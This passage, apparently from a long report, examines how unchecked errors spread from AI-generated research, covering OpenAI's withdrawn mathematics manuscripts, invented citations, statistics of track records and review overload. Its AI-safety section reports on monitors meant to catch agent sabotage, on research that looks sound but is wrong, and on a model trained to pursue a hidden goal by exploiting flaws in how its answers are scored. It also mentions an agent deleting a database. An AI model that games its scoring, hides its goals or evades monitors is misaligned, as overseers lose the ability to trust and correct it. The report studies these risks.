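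OpenAI faces a similar dispute over its Navier–Stokes proof. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who were working on the problem, alleged that the company had accessed their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denies. Buckmaster also thinks it is still unclear whether mathematicians who used AI models unknowingly supplied information that helped, according to ČT24's *AI vyřešila stovky matematických problémů, tvrdí OpenAI. Vědci protestují*.

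### How an unchecked error spreads

Alexey Grigorev knew within a day that his course database was gone. A wrong theorem causes no such obvious failure, so other researchers may use it for years.

One of OpenAI's manuscripts shows how quickly this can happen. Multiplying two square tables of numbers with n rows takes about n^ω operations by the best possible method, and nobody knows the exact value of ω (omega). The previous record showed that ω is at most about 2.37, and OpenAI's manuscript lowers this to 2.25. If n is a million, the new bound is smaller by a factor of about five:

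1,000,000^(2.37 − 2.25) = 1,000,000^0.12 ≈ 5.2

The method isn't yet practical, but the bound matters in theory because many other algorithms multiply tables of numbers as a step. For example, a known method for detecting triangles in a network with n points takes about n^ω operations. Anyone can substitute 2.25 for ω and prove a new result in one line. If OpenAI's proof is wrong, the new proof is wrong too, even though its author made no mistake.

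Some of OpenAI's manuscripts also depend on one another. thezvi describes a "quasi-Riemann hypothesis", which rules out zeros of the zeta function with a real part above 7/8, and a related paper on a conjecture from 1927. Mathematicians no longer need OpenAI's argument for the zeta function, because the Lean proof of the full Riemann Hypothesis in November implies the weaker result. Most manuscripts, though, will not be followed by a stronger theorem with a machine-checked proof.

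A paper that relies on many earlier results can easily inherit an error even when most results are sound. If each result has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all of them are right falls quickly:

| Earlier results the paper uses | Chance that all are right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 77% |
| 20 | 36% |

Mathematicians have always faced this risk. In practice, they know which results have held up over years of use, but they can't know this about hundreds of new manuscripts.

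Agents could make the problem worse. An agent that searches for a useful theorem may find one in an AI-written manuscript and cite it correctly. A reader who checks the citation will find that the manuscript exists and contains the theorem. The agent may also miss a later withdrawal notice if it is working from an old copy. OpenAI added a note to each of the three withdrawn manuscripts, but copies downloaded on the first day don't have it.

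Caveats also disappear as people repeat a claim. Engadget described OpenAI's results as "confirmed" by the company's new advisory group of mathematicians, but International Business Times reported that the group had not endorsed them. The group called the release the start of the work to understand the results. OpenAI consulted the group about how to publish, but the group disapproves of companies testing private models on hard open problems.

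Withdrawing a faulty paper can take a long time, even when people wrote it. In May 2025 a journal published a paper that analyzed 51 earlier studies and concluded that ChatGPT greatly improves students' performance. Some commentators treated it as among the strongest evidence available. The publisher, Springer Nature, retracted the paper in April 2026 because of discrepancies in the analysis, according to Computing's *Publisher withdraws study claiming ChatGPT boosts learning* (2026). Teachers and officials had nearly a year to act on its conclusion, and few of them are likely to read retraction notices.

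After a retraction, somebody has to work out which later results are affected. Citations are little help, because an author may cite a paper for its main theorem, for a minor lemma or only as background. Lean records exactly which earlier results and definitions each proof uses, so if someone corrects a definition and recompiles the library, every proof that no longer works produces an error. Most of OpenAI's results had no Lean version, so a person has to read each later paper to find out how it uses the earlier one.

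### Invented references

A reference to a paper that doesn't exist is one of the easiest errors to check, but many get past reviewers. GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, examined the 4,841 papers that NeurIPS accepted for its 2025 conference. In January 2026 it reported at least 100 invented references in 51 of them, or about 1%. Several reviewers had approved each of these papers.

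*HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined all the papers from three leading language technology conferences in 2024 and 2025. It found nearly 300 papers that cited at least one work that does not exist. Most were from 2025, and about half came from the most recent conference examined.

These counts don't measure how much of the research is wrong. The NeurIPS organisers pointed out that an incorrect reference does not necessarily invalidate a paper's content, and people also made mistakes in references before they had AI. But an author who includes an invented reference has not opened the source, and may not have checked other things an AI system wrote. Later authors who copy the reference can make it look real, because some academic search engines list a paper merely because others cite it.

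Software can compare every title in a bibliography with a library catalogue, so journals could soon catch most invented references. A real reference that doesn't support the sentence citing it is harder to catch. In the First Proof test, ChatGPT invented a "Quoted Theorem" and cited a real paper for it, so the reference would have passed a catalogue search.

### When agents study the safety of AI

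Some of the research agents now do is about AI safety. For example, the experiments in which agents used weaker models to train stronger ones are a way to study how people might supervise systems more capable than themselves.

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues in *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025) that mistakes in alignment research done by AI could be especially dangerous. He expects companies to ask AI systems how to make much more powerful successors safe. His main worry is that the systems will, without intending to deceive, produce research that looks good but is wrong, and that the people in charge will not be able to tell. A company could then go ahead with a dangerous system because it believes the problem is solved.

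A result of this kind can be wrong even if its calculations are correct. Suppose a company wants to deploy an agent with a monitor, a second model that should stop sabotage. To test the monitor, a research agent writes 300 examples of sabotage, and the monitor catches all of them. If the examples are a random sample of the sabotage that the monitor will face, it probably misses less than about 1%. But the research agent may have written only obvious examples, such as deleting a whole database. In that case, the 1% estimate doesn't apply to sabotage that looks like an ordinary bug, and someone who knows how these attacks work has to read the examples to notice the problem.

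In the persona paper, the agent failed to produce harmful behaviour, probably because the training data was poor. A company could be similarly misled if it took that failure as evidence that this kind of training is safe.

The best reply to Wentworth is that much safety research is experimental, so other people can test it without trusting the agent's reasoning. Joe Carlsmith argues this in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). He thinks experimental work is much easier to evaluate than conceptual work, such as arguments about how future systems will behave. Agents that do reliable experiments could also help people evaluate the conceptual work.

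An experiment at Anthropic supports him. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal, exploiting known flaws in how developers score a model's answers. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the goal. Three found it, and the fourth, which had no access to the model's internal workings or training data, did not. Researchers could use the same approach to test an agent's claim to have invented a way to detect hidden goals. If the method misses planted goals, the claim is wrong, however convincing the agent's paper is.

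Testing a claim by experiment would catch many errors, including some that a specialist would miss when reading the paper. It works less well when the claim is about a model more capable than any the researchers can test, or about behaviour that appears only when a model isn't being tested. Someone also has to run the experiment before the company relies on the result. OpenAI was able to withdraw three manuscripts one day after publishing them, but a company that deploys an unsafe system may not be able to reverse the harm.

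## When is it reasonable to rely on output that nobody has fully checked?

Researchers can't test everything they use, so they rely on colleagues' work every day. Hardwig (1985) argued in *Epistemic Dependence* that this is rational, and his argument is also the best case for relying on AI agents. His main example is a physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data. Five groups went through more than two million pictures to find 47 events involving short-lived "charmed" particles, and one of those groups spent about 60 person-years on its third of the data. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the paper.

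According to Hardwig, someone who can't judge the evidence for a claim can still have good reason to believe that somebody else has good evidence for it. A person who insisted on judging everything alone would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs. By the same reasoning, a biologist who accepts a statistician's analysis without understanding it might also accept an agent's.

But Hardwig also thinks that a chain of trust must end with someone who has the evidence. In the physics experiment, somebody understood each part of the work. When a company publishes an agent's proof that no person has understood, the chain ends with the agent.

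Hardwig also lists good reasons for a layperson not to defer to an expert, such as the expert having a stake in the answer or refusing to admit a mistake. These reasons matter less between experts, who can check for these problems by testing each other's arguments.

### Who answers for an agent's work?

People who trust a colleague usually rely on the colleague's training, reputation and answerability. An agent supplies little of this.

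A colleague's training is evidence of competence across a whole field, because someone who can do the hard parts can usually do the easy ones and knows which parts are hard. Agents' abilities are less even across tasks. The agents that Ríos-García and colleagues tested did well on procedural tasks but much worse when they had to form and test a hypothesis.

A scientist also keeps one reputation for a whole career, while a company may replace its best model within months. The company's reputation lasts longer, but the company sells the model, and Hardwig counts that kind of stake as a reason for doubt.

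Finally, a scientist who invents a result can lose their career, a risk that an agent doesn't face. The person who signs the agent's work can take responsibility for it by correcting errors, retracting the paper and accepting the blame, which gives them a reason to check it. However, a signature from someone who has not read the work adds no evidence that it is right.

A measured track record could partly replace checking. A laboratory compares a thermometer with known temperatures and then trusts it within the range tested. An agent could earn trust in the same way if specialists measured how often its work was right, without having to judge whether it was honest.

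### What a track record can prove

Suppose a specialist picks n of an agent's outputs at random, checks them, and finds no errors. If the agent's true error rate is q, the chance of such a clean sample is (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of q at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − q) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small q, ln(1 − q) is close to −q, so

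q ≈ 3 / n

The number of checks needed rises quickly. The First Proof referees spent at least 1.2 person-days on each answer in October, and the last column shows how long the checks would take at that rate.

| Clean checks | Error rate could still be as high as | Time needed for research proofs |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 36 person-days |
| 100 | 3% | 120 person-days |
| 300 | 1% | 360 person-days |
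| 3,000 | 0.1% | 3,600 person-days |

If someone checked a random sample of 30 of the 719 manuscripts that OpenAI left online in October and found none wrong, nearly 70 of the 719 could still be wrong. Some checks, though, are quick enough to do in bulk. If it takes a minute to confirm that a reference exists, a student can check 300 references in five hours.

The bound on the error rate is also too low if the specialist misses errors. In the *DeepFact* study, specialists working alone missed roughly 24% or more of the planted errors. If a specialist who catches 76% of errors finds none in 300 checks, the bound is about 1.3% rather than 1%. Even for a specialist who misses nothing, finding one error among the 300 would raise the bound from 1% to about 1.6%.

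More importantly, the bound applies only to work like the sample. If a laboratory finds no errors in 300 scripts that clean blood-pressure data, it learns very little about whether the same agent can choose a method for handling patients who drop out. A new model also needs a new sample, because it may make mistakes the old one never made even if it is better on average. The laboratory can save time by giving the new model the same 300 tasks and having the specialist check only the results that changed.

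A low average error rate can also hide a high error rate on unusual tasks. Suppose 95% of a laboratory's tasks are routine and the agent always gets them right, but it gets half of the others wrong. The overall error rate is 2.5%, and a random sample of 30 tasks has a 47% chance of containing no errors. If the sample contains none, a researcher with an unusual problem would see a perfect record but still face a 50% chance of a wrong answer.

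The calculation also assumes that errors are independent. If an agent writes 300 scripts by adapting one template, a mistake in the template can affect all of them, and checking all 300 is then little better than checking one. For example, the same wrong sign appeared in all three of OpenAI's withdrawn manuscripts.

### How to spend limited checking time

Since nobody can check everything, a researcher has to choose. A check is worth doing, on average, if

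q × c × L > k

where q is the chance that the output is wrong, c is the share of errors the check catches, L is the loss if an error gets through, and k is the cost of the check. The loss is larger if nobody can undo the error or if a lot of later work will depend on the output.

Suppose an AI agent makes a plot that a researcher will look at once and throw away. The plot has a 20% chance of being wrong, a wrong plot would waste half an hour, and a five-minute check would catch half of the errors. The check would save three minutes on average but take five, so the researcher should skip it.

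Now suppose an agent writes the schema for a five-year study, also with a 20% chance of a serious mistake. A two-hour review again catches half of the mistakes, but each one it misses takes 400 hours to repair. The review saves 40 hours of repairs on average. These numbers are invented, but the loss could easily be worse if the missing data, like the clinic's evening readings, can't be collected later. The review should happen before the first patient enrols, ideally with someone from the clinic who can describe awkward cases that the schema needs to handle.

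| Output | If it is wrong | Can someone undo it? | What depends on it | A sensible check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throwaway plot | A few wasted minutes | Yes | Nothing | A glance at the axes |
| Schema for a five-year study | Data missing or mixed up | Often not | Every later analysis | Expert review before collection starts |
| Lemma | A false step in a proof | Yes, but the error can be hard to trace | Anything from one draft to many papers | Formal proof, with an expert reading the statement |
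| Change to a live system | Lost data or a broken service | Only with a working backup | Everyone who uses the system | A person reads any plan that deletes something |

The amount of checking that output needs can change with its use. If a throwaway plot ends up in a grant application, somebody should check it then. A mathematician can leave a lemma unchecked in a draft that may be abandoned, provided the draft marks it as unchecked. Once other results depend on the lemma, an error in it would undermine them too, so it makes sense to ask an agent for a Lean proof at that point if it can produce one with little effort.

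Changes to a live system need different treatment, because a track record is almost useless for ruling out rare disasters. After 300 harmless changes, up to 1% of changes could still delete the database, which would mean about one deletion every two weeks for a team that makes 50 changes a week. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million harmless changes.

Making the error reversible is much easier. If the team has tested its backups, turned on deletion protection and kept the agent from running destructive commands, most mistakes will take an hour to fix instead of ruining the business. The team can then let the agent make small changes with little review. Grigorev adopted most of these measures after losing his course platform.

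### What happened when a company doubled its output

Agents can produce work so quickly that reviewers run out of time to make these choices well. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in pull requests. These are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before they become part of the product. The data covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

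The company reached its target after ten months. The average active developer's output rose from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, or 2.09 times the baseline. By then the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. AI does not necessarily explain the whole increase, since developers chose when to start using it. After allowing for trends that affected everyone, He and colleagues estimate that AI multiplied a developer's output by about 1.46.

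The company also had more active developers, so total pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as much to review.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| A review by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

For every 100 pull requests before the change, there were about 310 afterwards. The number that no person reviewed rose from roughly 11 to 99. The number with a written human comment also rose, from about 39 to 65, so the total amount of careful review increased, but it covered a much smaller share of the pull requests.

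Quality showed no sharp drop. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that undid an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after merging AI-authored code, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same part of the codebase.

He and colleagues interpret this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they can't rule out slower damage. Their measures miss bugs that nobody has found and code that will be hard to maintain. Developers may also have used AI for safer changes. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, faster than pull requests as a whole, though nobody knows how many of these bugs were in new AI-written code.

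The results are even less reassuring for research. Customers use a company's software every day and complain when it breaks, whereas a script that averages data from the wrong patients may run once and never cause a complaint.

Public code shows a similar but less consistent pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers projects from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those that did. Weighting the results by contributor removes this gap, so a few prolific people may account for it. Among "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents, the review rate fell below 30%. Their rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before the study could detect any AI-written pull requests, so AI can't explain all of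 the difference.

*On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most open-source pull requests that people wrote with AI were closed without an explicit review. Those from people who did not own the code went through faster, and with less scrutiny, than those from core members. Projects should want the opposite, because an outsider is less likely to know what a change might break.

AI-written code can take longer to review than human-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-generated code needed 11.8% more rounds of review than human-written code. He et al. found no extra rounds at their company, but AI-authored pull requests took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to merging.

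### Four decisions for a person

Eigner and colleagues propose reserving human attention for four decisions and letting software do the rest. In the blood-pressure study, they would work like this:

1. **Before the run,** the researcher writes down the claim, what would count as success, and any reading that the agent must not choose for itself. Here the researcher specifies "patients who completed the treatment".
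2. **After the tools have run,** the researcher looks at how the system interpreted the claim and at plain-language descriptions of what each script did. The description "averages all rows" should stand out.
3. **After the audit,** the researcher decides what to do about each mismatch. The options are to try again, accept the result with a label, change the claim openly, or stop and report the gap.
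4. **At the end,** the researcher accepts or rejects the verdicts, decides what to change in the paper, and confirms the record of who contributed what.

If the researcher leaves something open, the system applies a published rule that was fixed before any tool ran. For example, it uses two-sided statistical tests unless the plan specifies otherwise. This prevents an agent from choosing whichever reading gives the better result. The rule can still differ from what the researcher meant.

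The record of contributions lists the moments when the person or the AI changed the direction of the work. It gives no overall percentage for AI, because one correction to an idea and a thousand lines of code can't be measured on the same scale. The procedure has barely been tested, so nobody knows whether it saves time.

### Who takes responsibility for publication?

Some journals already require authors to disclose their use of AI. Eigner and colleagues, for instance, declare that Claude drafted their manuscript from an earlier version and ran the example, that they reviewed and revised the text, and that they take full responsibility for it. Readers can learn from such a declaration who is responsible, but not which claims somebody checked. Eigner and colleagues therefore suggest that journals also ask for the original claims, the chosen readings, and a note of whether each claim was checked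 by formal proof, by computation or not at all.

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), endorsed by the International Mathematical Union, sets out a similar principle for a whole field. Responsibility for correct arguments and complete citations "remains exclusively with the human authors", who should also disclose the tools they used. The declaration calls on mathematical organisations to set standards for AI-assisted results, such as a human description of the main argument, formal verification where appropriate, or outside review before submission. It accepts press releases and blog posts as a supplement to peer review, not a replacement.

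The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is a hard case for this principle. Levent Alpöge can reasonably take responsibility for the theorem, because many people have confirmed that Lean accepts it, but not for an explanation that he warned might make no sense. Requiring a human description of the argument would delay publication of a theorem that is almost certainly true, while requiring only formal verification would allow mathematicians to publish results that nobody understands.

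In *The Leiden Declaration*, profbachman makes a similar point, admiring much of the declaration but thinking that its recommendations do more to preserve the culture of mathematics than its values. This criticism has some force where a machine can establish certainty without the usual process. But the declaration also counts understanding among the values of mathematics, and a certificate from Lean does not provide that.

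### Rules for AI companies

The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) has written rules for proofs that nobody yet understands. Its nine unpaid members include the mathematician Timothy Gowers and the physicist Edward Witten. The group formed after OpenAI approached some of its members about an advisory board, which raised doubts about its independence. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) replies that no one from OpenAI takes part in the group's discussions and that members have signed nothing restricting what they say except confidentiality requirements.

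AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), published a week before OpenAI's October release, draws on more than 600 replies from mathematicians. If a mathematician fully understands an AI-generated result and takes responsibility for it, the usual rules apply: post a preprint, submit it to a journal and give talks. Otherwise, the company should do the following:

- search the literature for related ideas and cite them, even if the model found the ideas independently;
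- rewrite the proof in the style of an ordinary paper;
- put it in a repository that no AI company controls and that records later changes;
- publish the model's name, the prompts, a summary of its reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost;
- formalise the proof as far as possible, and state clearly what remains unformalised;
- explain how it chose the problems, and how many of comparable difficulty the model failed to solve;
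- help pay for the work of understanding the results, without directing that work.

The number of failures is especially useful for deciding what to trust, because passing an imperfect check means less when the model usually fails. The rule about repositories would make withdrawn papers easier to trace, since readers could see every change in a record that the company can't edit.

OpenAI followed some of this advice, for example by disclosing roughly how many problems it had tried and setting up procedures for revisions and citations. But it published the manuscripts in its own repository, and many of them were hard to read.

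The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM, 2026) objects that OpenAI ignored the group's central request that companies stop testing advanced problems on private models. According to The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’*, the group fears a two-tier system in which AI companies get ahead of everyone else. The association's members also pledge not to work with commercial AI companies at all. A boycott would protect mathematicians from unpaid checking but also leave fewer specialists to find errors in results that other people will use anyway.

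AGMAI's rules are only advisory. At a meeting at the Royal Society in London on 29 October, many mathematicians complained that AI companies were not keeping their promises to be more open, Hindustan Times reports. They thought the secrecy made needless errors more likely.

Universities, unlike the companies, control whether checking counts towards a career. Unless it does, a young mathematician who spends a year confirming an AI-written proof may have little to show a hiring committee. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), from a meeting of 32 mathematicians in October, recommends that universities change their incentives as the value of different kinds of scholarly work shifts, and that subject experts guide the building of formal libraries. The participants acknowledge that many of their proposals may temporarily add to the workload of academic staff.
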